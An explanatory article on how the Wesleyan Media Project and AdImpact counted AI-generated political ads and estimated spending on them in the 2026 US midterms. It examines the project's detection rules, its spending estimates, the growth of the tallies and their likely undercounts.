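# The Wesleyan Media Project's tallies of AI-generated political ads in the 2026 US midterms

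## What is the Wesleyan Media Project, and how are political ads tracked?

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracks political advertising in the United States. During the campaign for the 2026 midterms, the elections for Congress and most state governorships halfway through a president's term, it began listing ads that sponsors had made or altered with artificial intelligence. In May it counted 33 such ads and about $20 million of spending on them, figures it published in a release mostly about primary elections (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives totals of 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*,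 reports that the project had counted 220 ads and more than $137 million by October 11.

A commercial firm, AdImpact, detects the ads and estimates what sponsors paid to run them. The project's staff and students then work out which of the ads involved AI. An error at either stage carries through to the published totals.

### Origins, staff and funding

The Wesleyan Media Project started in 2010. Early that year, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* opened the way for corporations and unions to spend without limit on federal campaigns, and many politicians and scholars expected a flood of 30-second attack ads. Interest groups with enough money could already buy data on who was advertising and where, but the public could not. The project aimed to make that information public, according to its *Project Background*.

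Before the Wesleyan Media Project, the Wisconsin Advertising Project tracked political ads from 1998 to 2008. It disbanded in 2009. A company called CMAG used equipment that detected commercials in the television signal and took a snapshot every four or five seconds. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CMAG assembled the snapshots into a storyboard, and students under the political scientist Ken Goldstein recorded what was in the ad. The Wesleyan group kept this division of labour but had better material to work with. At its launch, the Wesleyan Media Project (2010) promised a full video file of every ad, along with the date, time, market, station and program of each showing.

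Three political science professors direct the project: Erika Franklin Fowler of Wesleyan, Michael Franz of Bowdoin College, and Travis Ridout of Washington State University. They work with a program manager and a handful of other staff. Two supervisors oversee the coders, who are student research assistants who watch ads and record their features by fixed rules.

Wesleyan University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and the arts, paid for the 2026 tracking. Knight has backed the project from the beginning. *Knight Foundation Supports Wesleyan Media Project* (Rubenstein, 2014) put Knight's grant for the 2014 midterms at $74,851, which suggests how small the project is compared with the industry it tracks. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that traces money in politics, supplies information on candidates and on what outside groups disclose about themselves.

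Most of what the project publishes is not about AI. In the autumn of an election year, it publishes a release about every two weeks on who is spending how much in which race. A typical release, from May 14, put spending on House, Senate and governors' races at $1.7 billion since January 1, 2025 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Broadcast television accounted for 42 percent of that, connected TV 29 percent, digital platforms 14 percent and local cable 12 percent. Other releases cover the content of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project found in June that 55 percent of broadcast airings in House and Senate races had mentioned Donald Trump, and a release listed among its *2026 Elections* reports in late October showed more discussion of government ethics in federal general-election ads than in any cycle back to 2012. The project also publishes summaries after each election and provides data for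 other researchers.

The project added the AI tally to this routine, calling it a new line of analysis when it first appeared on May 28.

### How AdImpact finds the ads

No public register lists every political ad in the United States. Television stations are supposed to upload their political ad contracts to a public file kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, and Facebook and Google publish reports on the political ads they carry. Connected TV (CTV), meaning television delivered through streaming services, apps and internet-connected devices, has no comparable records, a gap AdImpact complains about in *CTV Integration*, a brochure it wrote after the 2022 elections.

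So researchers buy the data. Through 2024 the project bought its television data from CMAG, the Wisconsin group's old supplier, which changed hands and names several times. In 2025 the project switched to AdImpact. In AdImpact's announcement, Fowler said the attraction was the breadth of the data across platforms. A partnership announcement is unlikely to mention doubts, but her reason is plausible because so much political money has moved to streaming.

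For ordinary television, AdImpact monitors the national broadcast networks, more than 1,100 local stations, regional sports networks and dozens of national cable channels, covering all 210 US media markets. When its system detects a new ad, it captures the ad and creates a "fingerprint", a digital signature based on the ad's sound and picture. The system then recognises the ad wherever it airs and logs the time and place of each showing. Staff run a quality check, and further processing adds a transcript, an audience figure and a cost.

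The Cook Political Report's *Battleground Issue Tracker* (2026), a weekly ranking of campaign issues that uses AdImpact's data, reports that AdImpact records more than a billion television ad occurrences a day and has catalogued over 1.8 million distinct ads, most of which are presumably not political. AdImpact's political database is much smaller. The company's *Political Projection Report* (2026) counts over 57,000 unique ads and over 37 million airings, collected over more than a decade. If those two totals cover the same ads, the average political ad has aired about 650 times.

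Connected TV (CTV) needs a different method because nobody can record every stream to every home. AdImpact starts with its library of ads already seen on ordinary television. Software in a panel of about 20 million smart TVs recognises those ads when they play, and AdImpact then models the total number of times viewers in each market saw each ad and what that cost. By this description, an ad that ran only on streaming would have had no entry in the library to match. But the brochure is a few years old, and AdImpact has since announced an alert system for new CTV ads, so the gap may have narrowed.

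Digital spending is simpler to track because AdImpact takes Facebook and Google figures from the platforms' own transparency reports. In the project's tables, "digital" means Meta (the owner of Facebook), Google, Snapchat and X.

### How AdImpact puts a price on them

AdImpact's dollar figures are estimates, since the company does not see sponsors' bank statements. The project uses the estimate for each ad without adjusting it. AdImpact's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the fullest public account of the method, but the page is undated and describes older versions of the company's products, so details may have changed.

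According to that account, the estimate for a television ad draws on records of ad buys and on contracts in the FCC's public file. Stations tell AdImpact's analysts when a sponsor books time, and the analysts enter the amount. They do not count buys that a campaign has announced to reporters but not yet booked. AdImpact's software downloads the contracts, converts the scanned pages to text and extracts the rates. An algorithm then assigns a price to each airing, using the station, the type of advertiser, the hour, the date and other data.

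AdImpact acknowledges that handwriting, crooked scans and faded type make contracts hard to read, that some contracts have missing pages, and that some stations upload them late or not at all. The company flags contracts with possible errors, and staff correct them by hand. Its product that priced individual airings also left out local cable, although AdImpact tracked cable spending through ad buys.

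The spending estimates in a total are therefore not all equally reliable. Broadcast estimates are based on contracts that list actual prices, while CTV estimates, which made up nearly a third of the spending the project had tracked by May, are based on a sample of television sets and a model. The project cites outside studies that compared stations' own buy sheets with CMAG's data and found CMAG highly reliable at tracking which ads had aired. But those studies tested the old supplier's record of airings, so they are weaker evidence that AdImpact's prices are accurate.

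### What the project's coders add

AdImpact's data show which ads ran, where, when and roughly how much they cost. The project's staff first research who sponsored, or paid for, each ad. The sponsor may be a candidate, a party or an outside group. Identifying it can take some work because groups often have names that reveal little about them, such as Center for Democratic Priorities and American Measure in the 2026 data.

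Coders then watch the video and answer a long list of questions about it, including what its tone is, which issues come up, whether the favoured candidate narrates, whether there is music, and whether the voiceover is a man or a woman. They also note "magic words", phrases such as "vote for" that legally mark an ad as open campaigning. In 2026 they began to flag signs of AI, which was one of several ways an ad could reach the project's list.

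### One ad, three totals

To see what the different totals measure, suppose a Senate candidate pays for a 30-second ad attacking her opponent, and local stations air it 500 times in October.

A television ad that runs 500 times adds one to a count of unique ads, however many times it runs. It adds 500 to a count of airings, because each showing is one airing. Estimated spending is AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor paid for those showings. According to AdImpact, candidates paid an average of $555 per showing in October 2024. At that rate, the ad would add $277,500 to a spending total.

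If an outside group bought the same 500 slots, the estimate would rise to $654,000, even though viewers would see the same ad just as often. Stations must offer their lowest rates to candidates close to an election, but not to outside groups, which paid an average of $1,308 per slot in October 2024. Location matters about as much. In the five largest markets, candidates paid $1,666 on average, which would raise the candidate's own bill to $833,000.

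The gap between money and airings also appears in real races. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that from September 28 to October 11, spending on the Republican side of Senate races was 36 percent higher than on the Democratic side, but Republican airings on broadcast television were only 20 percent higher. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the spending figure includes other media. Still, as the invented ad would suggest, Ridout's explanation was that Republicans were relying more on outside groups and so were paying more per ad.

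If the candidate also spends $50,000 on streaming and Facebook ads, the dollar total rises by that amount but the number of airings stays the same, because only television ads are counted as airings. The project reported its AI tallies in May and September in ads and dollars, not airings, so readers cannot tell from them how often anyone saw an AI ad.

Suppose next that three seconds of the ad show the opponent saying something he never said. That is a deepfake, which is video or audio that depicts a person doing or saying something they didn't. If small print tells viewers that the sponsor used AI, the ad carries an AI disclaimer. An ad can have either without the other. It can also use AI without containing a deepfake, for example to generate an empty factory as a backdrop, and the project would still want it on the list.

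The estimated spending on an ad is the same whether AI produced three seconds of it or all thirty. The estimate covers the cost of running the ad but not of making it, so using a video generator instead of a film crew does not change the figure. The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors paid to show ads with AI material in them. AdImpact's data do not show how much they spent on AI.

### Where the counts fall in the calendar

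American campaign spending is usually counted in two-year cycles, and this one ran from January 1, 2025 to election day on November 3, 2026. In June AdImpact projected that political advertisers of every kind would spend a record $11.6 billion over the cycle. It had tracked $4.0 billion by June 1, about twice what the project had reported for the period to late May, mainly because AdImpact's total includes ballot measures and races for state legislature, mayor and judge, while the project's regular totals cover Congress and governors. The calculated share of political advertising that used AI would therefore be very different depending on which total was used.

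Most ad spending also comes late in the campaign. In past cycles, according to AdImpact, 58 to 67 percent of it came between August and November, including 28 to 36 percent in October alone. Prices rise over the same months. In 2024, rates were 38 percent higher in September than in the spring, and candidates then paid another 20 percent more in October and 13 percent more in November. An AI ad that ran 500 times in the last week of the 2026 campaign would probably have added much more to the dollar total than the same ad in April. The May tally came before most of that spending, and the October tally stopped 23 days before the election.

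## How did the project decide that an ad was made with AI?

The project added an ad to its list if the ad carried an AI disclaimer, a news outlet reported that it used AI, AdImpact identified it as using AI, or a coder suspected AI and the project's team confirmed it. For each listed ad, the project then recorded AdImpact's estimate of the spending on it, which party the sponsor belonged to or supported, and whether the ad had a disclaimer.

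That was the procedure by September. In May the coders had barely started work, and the project had no settled rule for handling their suspicions, so some of the growth between the two counts probably comes from a wider search.

### Four ways onto the list

A disclaimer is the best evidence of the four because it comes from the sponsor. Sponsors add disclaimers partly because of state law. No federal law requires one, but by June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A cautious sponsor might put a disclaimer on an ad that used very little AI, and the project would still count it.

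The project wrote only that it had searched for ads with a disclaimer, without describing how. Disclaimers can be hard to find. A notice in the corner of a video, for example, would not appear in a transcript of the voiceover. A team described in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* had a similar problem when compiling an archive of AI use in campaigns. It tried to download ads and search them by keyword, but the downloaded data did not include the labels that marked ads as "digitally created". The team instead went through Meta's and Google's ad libraries by eye, looking for the small gray line with those words. These labels sit beside the ad and are not part of it, so they are not disclaimers in the sense used here.

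The project also followed news coverage, which was plentiful in 2026. In February, The Texas Tribune (2026) was already reporting that candidates in the state's primaries were using AI to mock opponents and dramatize attacks. Some reporters looked for AI ads themselves. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026), for example, drew on the agency's own review of publicly available ads. Identifying an ad as AI-made from news coverage is only as reliable as the reporting, since a reporter may have had confirmation from the campaign or may have judged by how the ad looked.

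AdImpact's role is the least documented. In both May and September, the project accepted ads that AdImpact had reported as containing AI-generated or AI-enhanced content, but the project did not explain how AdImpact identified them. AdImpact also keeps its own count of AI ads, so the two organisations' lists are not fully independent.

The project's own detection relied on its coders, who could flag an ad that seemed to involve AI while they recorded its other features. The team had to confirm the flag before the ad went on the list. The Wesleyan Media Project's description of this step doesn't mention detection software or any contact with sponsors, so confirmation may have meant a second look by more experienced people. That would work well for an ad showing a politician doing something absurd, but less well for a street scene, where a coder and a supervisor could easily both mistake a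 generated scene for a real one, or the reverse.

The project did not publish how many ads it found by each route. Its percentages for disclaimers imply that about 16 of the 33 ads in May had one, and about 51 of the 164 in September. At least about 113 of the September ads must therefore have come from news reports, AdImpact or coders. If all the ads on the May list stayed on it, the project added 131 over the summer, about 96 of them without a disclaimer. Coders may have found many of those, but so may reporters, who had more to write about as the election approached.

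### What changed between May and September

The Wesleyan Media Project described its method twice in each release, in the main text and in a note headed "About the Data". The descriptions in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, released on May 28, 2026, and in the September 4 release compare as follows.

| | May 28 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimer in the ad | Enough to list the ad | Enough to list the ad |
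| Report by news media or AdImpact | Enough to list the ad | Enough to list the ad |
| Coder's flag | The project investigates ads that coders flag as "potentially" using AI | Enough if coders flag the ad as "likely" to use AI and the team confirms it |
| Progress of the coding | Just started, and not up to date on ads aired through May 24 | Not mentioned |
| What the staff watched for | Deepfakes | AI visuals as well as deepfakes |
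| Sponsor's side | Conservative or Republican; liberal or Democratic; neither | Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups; pro-Democratic sponsors; the rest |
| Spending | AdImpact's method, in a general line about all ad spending | AdImpact's estimate for each ad identified |
| Media covered | Broadcast television, CTV and digital | Broadcast television, CTV and digital |
| Warning of an undercount | Yes | Yes, in the same words |

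The method stayed mostly the same. The main changes were that the project treated coders' flags differently and its staff looked for a wider range of things.

It is hard to tell from the May rules whether the 33 ads could have included one that only a coder had noticed. In the main text, the project wrote that it had kept a close watch for deepfakes, which implies that its staff could find AI ads themselves. But in the note, it defined the tally by disclaimers and by reports from the news media or AdImpact, and separately mentioned coders' flags as something it investigated. There cannot have been many such ads, because the coding was so far behind.

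By September the project had settled on listing any ad with a confirmed flag. The coding had probably caught up by then too. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), published on August 13, already reported which issues came up in local broadcast ads through August 2. Coders normally record issues, but the project could have taken them from transcripts, so this suggests but doesn't prove that coders had watched all those ads.

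The project also broadened its criteria from deepfakes to AI visuals in general. A deepfake has to show a person, usually a recognisable one, but under the September rules a coder could also flag an invented crowd, a burning city or an empty factory. If an ad with an AI-made factory had run in April with no disclaimer or press coverage, the project would almost certainly have left it out in May unless AdImpact had identified it. By September, the project could have added the ad to its list and counted its April spending, which would have raised the total even if no sponsor had done anything new over the summer.

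The published figures do not show how often this happened. Finding out would require each ad's first air date, and when and how the project found it. The wider search also found a different kind of ad, so percentages from the two lists, such as the share with a disclaimer, do not reliably measure how sponsors' behaviour changed.

Press accounts suggest no further change in October. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) described the 220 ads as made at least partly with AI. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) described them in nearly the same way and reported that AdImpact had again supplied the spending estimates. Neither mentioned a new rule, but reporters seldom discuss coding rules and could have missed a small revision.

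### How much AI was enough?

"At least partly" fits the definition the project had used since May, which covered ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools. The project set no minimum amount of AI use. Rogelberg describes a range of possible uses, from replacing stock footage of a handshake to generating a candidate's likeness.

Taken literally, the definition is even broader. An editor who used an AI tool to remove background noise has enhanced the ad with AI, and arguably so has a consultant who asked a chatbot to tighten the script, but viewers could not know about either. In practice, the project counted an ad as AI-made if its sponsor admitted using AI or if a reporter, AdImpact or a coder noticed it. The list therefore consists mostly of ads with visible or declared AI, and the project's directors acknowledge that it misses other uses.

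The project could also have counted an ad as made with AI when it wasn't. Campaigns were putting opponents into embarrassing pictures long before image generators existed, and computer graphics can look artificial without any AI, so a coder who saw a crude composite in 2026 might well have suspected AI. The confirmation step should have caught some of these cases, but the project has not published an error rate for it.

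Both notes also lack a rule for different versions of the same ad. Sponsors often cut a 30-second ad to 15 seconds or change the last few seconds for another district. If the project counted each version as a unique ad, the number of ads would rise but the spending total would not change.

### Two ads, step by step

In May, Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, gave an example from the race for governor of Maine. The ad showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Franz called it an obvious deepfake, the kind the project could catch.

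The project could have found this ad by any of the four routes. If the ad had a disclaimer, the project's search could have found it. Franz brought the ad up while explaining that many states do not require labels, but he did not mention whether it had one. A Maine reporter could have written about it, AdImpact could have identified it, or a staff member could have spotted it by watching, since a former Democratic president is unlikely to congratulate a Republican candidate on his cash. Franz's wording fits that last possibility best, but "catch" could cover any of them, and the project did not say which it was.

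Next, the project would have looked up AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor had paid to run the ad. It would then have classified the sponsor, because an ad's category depends on who paid for it, not whom it attacked. Franz did not name the sponsor, but it may well have been a rival Republican or a group supporting one, since Maine had not yet held its primary and a link to Obama would hurt a candidate most among Republican voters. If so, the project would have counted the ad as Republican even though it made a Republican look corrupt.

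The other example is a campaign ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, who is running for Senate against James Talarico, a Democrat. Rogelberg wrote that the ad showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender. Talarico responded that the ad contained lies about him. Rogelberg used the ad to illustrate the trend and did not say it was among the project's 220 ads.

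It is doubtful that the project could have identified this ad from a disclaimer. Rogelberg did not mention one, and a bill that would have required it came up in the Texas legislature in 2025 but, The Texas Tribune's account implies, did not become law. Paxton's campaign could still have added a disclaimer voluntarily. News coverage is a more likely source, because Talarico's response drew attention to the ad. Rogelberg's own article appeared on October 21, ten days after the period covered by the October tally and six days after the tally's publication, so it could not have put the ad on that list, but earlier coverage could have. A coder who came across the ad would surely have flagged it, and AdImpact could also have identified it.

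The ad also had to meet the project's definition of an ad, so it matters whether the campaign paid to show it. Rogelberg linked to a copy that Paxton had posted on X, where posting a video is free. If Paxton's campaign also paid X, Facebook or a television station to show the ad, AdImpact could have recorded that spending. If the campaign did not pay, the ad would have added nothing to the dollar total, however many people watched it, and might not have belonged on a list of ads that ran on broadcast television, CTV and digital venues.

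Even a paid version of the ad may not have added much to the $137 million. The Wesleyan Media Project put spending by Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, at $0.67 million from September 28 to October 11, out of $96.27 million for the whole race. Outside groups spent $74.08 million. If Paxton's campaign alone paid for the ad, it spent at most $0.67 million on it in those two weeks, though that figure might not include payments shared with the party. Press attention is a poor guide to how much an ad contributed to the total.

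### What the dollar figure measures

The project added up AdImpact's spending estimates for every ad on the list, counting the full amount however much of the ad was made with AI. An ad whose only AI content was a three-second handshake added $1 million to the total if its sponsor spent $1 million showing it, while a video made entirely with AI added $5,000 if its sponsor spent that much promoting it on Facebook. The total reflects what sponsors spent to show the ads, so it doesn't measure how much AI material voters saw or how much the AI mattered to each ad.

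Counting the whole ad is a defensible choice. An alternative would be to count only the seconds that contained AI, which would reduce the $1 million counted for the ad to $100,000 if it was 30 seconds long. But someone would have to time the AI material in every ad, which is often impossible when a tool has altered the whole picture slightly. It would also be misleading in its own way, because three seconds of a candidate saying something shocking may be the point of the entire ad.

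The project's regular spending tables include local cable, network cable, radio and satellite, but in both May and September it described the AI tally as covering ads on broadcast television, CTV and digital venues. That description may have been shorthand. If it was meant literally, the AI spending figure leaves out anything a sponsor paid to run the same ad on cable, and dividing that figure by the project's regular totals would compare different sets of media.

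The project presented its totals as minimums, with phrases such as "at least $80 million". That is reasonable for missed ads, which would have raised the total. But the dollar amounts are AdImpact's estimates, which can be too high or too low. The total is a minimum only if any overestimates and any ads listed by mistake add up to less than the spending the project missed. They probably do, because many uses of AI are invisible, but the project has not shown this with figures.

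Disclosures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, could help check individual ads. EconoTimes reported on one ad that might be checked this way, a video from a group called The Front Line Action against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. Its AI-generated scenes showed cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and it had an AI disclaimer. An FEC filing of September 14 listed two independent expenditures (spending that a group does not coordinate with a candidate) opposing El-Sayed, $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for media production.

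If both payments were for that video, the $80,000 is the figure comparable with AdImpact's estimate. The project's total leaves out production costs such as the $12,187.50 payment, which was 13 percent of the combined bill. That payment would presumably have covered all the work on the video, so the AI would have cost less than that. With a $1 million media buy, the same production payment would be about 1 percent of the combined bill.

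The match is uncertain, however. The filing did not identify a specific ad, and EconoTimes did not make clear whether the project had listed this one or report an AdImpact estimate for it. The filing therefore helps show what the dollar figure includes, but not whether AdImpact's estimate was accurate. To check that, someone would need the project's list of ads, with the estimate for each, to compare with the payments sponsors reported to the FEC.

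## How many AI ads were found, and how fast did the total grow?

The Wesleyan Media Project published three counts of AI ads during the campaign. The total grew from 33 ads in the first count, in late May, to 220 in the third, in mid-October. Estimated spending on the ads rose about sevenfold over the same period.

| Release | Data cut-off | AI ads | Estimated spending | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
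| May 28 | Probably May 24 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 |
| September 4 | Not stated | 164 | Just under $80 million | About $490,000 |
| October 15 | October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | About $620,000 |

Each row is a running total for the cycle so far, so adding the rows together would count some ads more than once. The May cut-off is inferred from the other spending tables in that release, which end on May 24. The September release has no stated cut-off, so the calculations below use September 4, the latest possible date.

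*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, by two of the project's directors (Franz and Ridout, 2026), ran in Salon on October 6. Its figures are almost certainly the September ones, rounded up or with a few late additions. Anyone who took October 6 as the date of the data would conclude that sponsors had spent $57 million on AI ads in the five days to October 11.

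By October the ads had run in 34 states, according to Greenwood, so the total didn't come from a handful of big Senate races alone. There is no matching number for May or September, so the figure doesn't show whether AI ads were spreading to new places.

### Spending per ad

Average spending per ad fell from about $600,000 in May to $490,000 in September, then rose to $620,000 in October.

The drop may have come from the project's wider search over the summer. News reports and AdImpact would tend to pick up the most prominent ads first, and coders going through the rest would find more cheap ones. Many ads on the September list had probably also just started running, so their sponsors still had more to spend on them. By October, some had been on the air for weeks at higher autumn prices.

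Dividing the growth in spending by the number of new ads overstates what each new ad cost, because the ads already on the list kept running. From September to October the total rose by about $57 million and the list grew by 56 ads, which comes to just over $1 million per new ad, twice the September average. But if, for example, sponsors spent $30 million of that after September 4 on the 164 ads the project had already found, the 56 new ads would account for only $27 million, or about $480,000 each, which is close to the September average.

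The project would have to publish spending for each ad to settle this, and those figures would also show how uneven the amounts were. An average of $620,000 could come from 220 ads with similar spending, or from ten ads at $10 million each and 210 at less than $200,000 each. The second pattern seems closer to how campaigns buy advertising, but the published totals fit both.

### Growth per week

The counts are unevenly spaced, more than three months apart and then about five weeks, so weekly rates are easier to compare.

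| Period | Weeks | Ads added | Spending added | Ads per week | Spending per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 to September 4 | 14.7 | 131 | About $60 million | 9 | $4.1 million |
| September 4 to October 11 | 5.3 | 56 | About $57 million | 11 | $10.8 million |

Weekly spending rose more than two and a half times, while the number of ads added per week hardly changed. Most of the faster growth in autumn therefore came from sponsors spending more on each ad, including ads from earlier in the year.

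These weekly rates depend on the cut-off date for the September count, which is missing. If the data ended on Sunday, August 30, the rates would be $4.3 million and $9.5 million, which makes little difference. But if the data ended on August 9, the cut-off for the project's mid-August release, they would be $5.5 million and $6.3 million, and the acceleration would almost disappear. A four-week lag seems unlikely for a count that depends on AdImpact's current estimates, but the project didn't rule it out.

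### How much of the growth was real?

In 2026, sponsors used more AI, the project searched more thoroughly for AI-generated ads, and campaign advertising increased overall as the election approached. Any of these changes could have raised the total.

The best evidence of a real increase is in the May release. Ridout pointed out that 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April. The other 13 had appeared over the previous 15 months, so the rate had risen from less than one a month to about ten. The Wesleyan Media Project dated these ads by when they first ran, so discovering an old ad late would not have inflated the spring count.

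Even so, the project may have missed more of the old ads than the new ones, because its coding had barely begun in May. Reporters were paying more attention to AI ads by the spring of 2026, and an ad that ran for a week in the summer of 2025 could easily have escaped notice. But it would take a lot of such ads to cancel out a tenfold increase.

A 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants also found that AI use is growing. Greenwood reports that 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Much of that use was for tasks such as data analysis and fundraising emails, which would not add to the project's count of ads. The survey supports the upward trend but cannot explain a sevenfold rise in spending.

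The growth from May to September is the hardest to interpret, because the project changed its search between the two counts. The number of ads rose fivefold and spending rose fourfold. Some of the 131 extra ads had surely run before May 24, so part of the added spending dates from before then. The tally grew by an average of $4.1 million a week, but sponsors probably spent less than that per week on AI ads over the summer.

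The September and October totals are easier to compare, since the project does not seem to have changed its method again. Over those five weeks, the number of ads on the list grew by a third and the spending on them by about 70 percent. Some of the added spending may predate the September tally, because coders kept finding ads and AdImpact fills in prices as stations upload their contracts. The larger complication is that political advertising usually increases as an election approaches.

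Political advertising surges after Labor Day. In late May, sponsors were spending about $105 million a week on all races for Congress and governor. The Wesleyan Media Project found that Senate races alone drew nearly $500 million between September 8 and 27, or about $175 million a week. It put spending on the two parties' Senate candidates over the next two weeks at $463 million, or more than $230 million a week. A sponsor that had put the same small share of its budget into AI ads all year would have spent far more on them in October than in June.

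### AI ads as a share of all political advertising

Dividing spending on AI ads by all ad spending removes most of the seasonal effect. The May figures both come from one Wesleyan Media Project release, which put total ad spending on races for Congress and governor at just under $2 billion and spending on AI ads at $19.7 million, or about 1 percent of the total.

The $2 billion also includes cable, radio and satellite, which the AI tally may leave out. Media other than broadcast television, CTV and digital made up about 15 percent of the $2.23 billion total in a mid-June table from the Wesleyan Media Project. Excluding them would raise the May share to nearly 1.2 percent.

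The two totals may also cover different races. The project never restricted the AI tally to races for Congress and governor, and by September its list included issue ads that supported no candidate. An AI ad in a mayoral race could have counted towards the $19.7 million but not the $2 billion, which would make the share slightly too high. The two problems skew the share in opposite directions, and about 1 percent is a fair summary.

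The Wesleyan Media Project put all ad spending at almost $3 billion through August 9, the nearest total available for comparison with the September AI figure. The $80 million for AI ads would be 2.7 percent of that, but the AI count probably included several more weeks of spending. All ad spending had been growing by roughly $90 million a week since late May. At that rate, it would have reached about $3.3 billion by September 4, and the AI share would have been about 2.4 percent.

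The estimate for October is rougher. Adding Senate spending from September 8 to October 11 to the August figure gives about $3.9 billion, which is too low because it leaves out spending on House and governors' races after August 9 and on Senate races between August 9 and September 8. The AI share by October 11 was therefore at most about 3.5 percent.

AdImpact projected $11.6 billion in political advertising of every kind. Even if sponsors had already spent all of that by October 11, the $137 million would have been 1.2 percent of it. In May, the AI share was only about 0.5 percent of the $4.0 billion that AdImpact had tracked by June 1. So the share at least doubled between May and October, unless AdImpact's projection was far too low. The autumn surge cannot explain that increase, but the wider search could explain some of it.

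The evidence that the share kept rising after Labor Day is weaker. Over the summer, the AI total grew by about $4.1 million a week and all tracked spending by about $90 million a week, so AI ads accounted for about 4.5 percent of new spending. From early September to October 11, the AI total grew by $57 million, equal to about 6 percent of the roughly $960 million spent on Senate races alone. If sponsors spent at least a third as much on House and governors' races as on the Senate, the AI share of new spending was no higher in the autumn than in the summer.

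The summer percentage is too high, however, because it includes old spending on ads that the project found late, so AI's share of new spending could still have been rising in the autumn. The jump from $4 million to $11 million a week isn't evidence that it was, because advertising as a whole grew at a similar pace.

*Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026), an article in the online magazine Futurism, puts AI's share of midterm ad spending at nearly a quarter, which is far too high. If the $137 million spent on AI ads were a quarter of the total, sponsors would have spent only about $550 million on the midterms. They spent an amount equal to most of that on Senate races alone in the two weeks before October 11.

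### The 2024 baseline

Greenwood reports that the project identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. The October 2026 total is at least 2,740 times that amount.

Candidates paid an average of $555 per showing of a television ad in October 2024, so $50,000 would have bought about 90 showings. That is very few for a presidential election year, which could mean that the project looked for AI ads less thoroughly in 2024 than in 2026.

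The Wesleyan Media Project probably did not count AI ads in 2024 the way it did in 2026. The AI count was new in May 2026, so the project had no running tally in 2024. Its staff may have gone back through the 2024 ads later, or added up the few that coders or reporters had noticed at the time. The project also still relied on its old data supplier, CMAG, in 2024. Fewer states required disclaimers then, which would have removed one of the easiest ways to find the ads.

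These differences make the ratio of 2,740 close to meaningless. The 2024 total is so small that one missed ad could change the ratio enormously. If the project had missed an ad with a $450,000 budget, the true 2024 total would be at least ten times what it found, and the ratio would drop to about 300.

Spending on AI ads rose sharply even if the 2024 figure was far too low. If that figure captured only 1 percent of what sponsors spent, the true amount would be about $5 million, and the 2026 total would still be 27 times larger, without correcting for ads the project missed in 2026. Greenwood attributes the growth to AI tools becoming more abundant, easier to use and more precise between 2024 and 2026, which fits a large increase from a low level.

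### Where the $187 million figure comes from

After the election a higher total, $187 million in spending, began to circulate. Deck (2026) reported it on November 12 in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a brief item for Nieman Lab, which covers the news business. Deck credited the figure to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute, and added that it was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. The item does not include the number of ads, the cut-off date or who did the counting, and its link for the dollar figure is broken.

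The comparison with 2024 suggests that the $187 million figure came from the project. Dividing it by 3,000 gives about $62,000, so the 2024 amount must have been smaller than that. The project's 2024 figure of under $50,000 fits, and another organisation seems unlikely to have independently arrived at such a small baseline. However, AdImpact might have, since it keeps its own count, or Tuquero could have combined a new total from another source with the project's old baseline.

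The size of the increase is plausible too. If the count ran to election day, total AI ad spending grew by about $50 million in the 23 days after October 11, or $15 million a week. That is 40 percent faster than in the previous five weeks, which is reasonable for the most expensive part of the campaign. If the count stopped on October 25, when the project's last regular two-week reporting period ended, the total would have grown by $25 million a week, which is harder to believe.

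One reason to doubt the figure is that the project does not appear to have published it in a release. As of November 24, the project's list of releases contained nothing newer than October 30. However, the project could have given the number directly to a reporter.

The other reason is the party breakdown. Deck wrote that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but the share in the project's October count was 81 percent. To reach 90 percent, the project would have had to add about 200 ads in a month, all of them Republican. It had added only 56 from all sponsors between September and October. Deck may have loosely described a share of spending as a share of ads, or someone else may have done the counting.

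The $187 million is more likely than not an update of the project's tally, but the evidence is too thin to treat it as a fourth entry in the series. Without an ad count, nobody can calculate an average per ad or tell whether the extra $50 million went to new ads or to ones already on the list. The October 11 total is the last one that definitely came from the project.

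## Why do the project's directors say the counts are too low?

The project's directors say that even the October total of 220 ads and $137 million is too low. They argue that sponsors can often use AI without disclosing it, and that it is often impossible to notice in a finished ad.

In the Wesleyan Media Project's May release, Michael Franz said the analysis "most certainly understates" spending on AI ads because the federal government and many states do not require labels. The project could catch obvious deepfakes but was missing less obvious uses. The release also quotes Travis Ridout, but only on how quickly AI ads were multiplying.

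In September the Wesleyan Media Project described its list as "a minimum of 164" ads and wrote that for many ads it is hard to know for certain whether the sponsor used AI. Greenwood, summarising the October analysis, wrote that 220 was almost certainly an undercount and gave the same two reasons.

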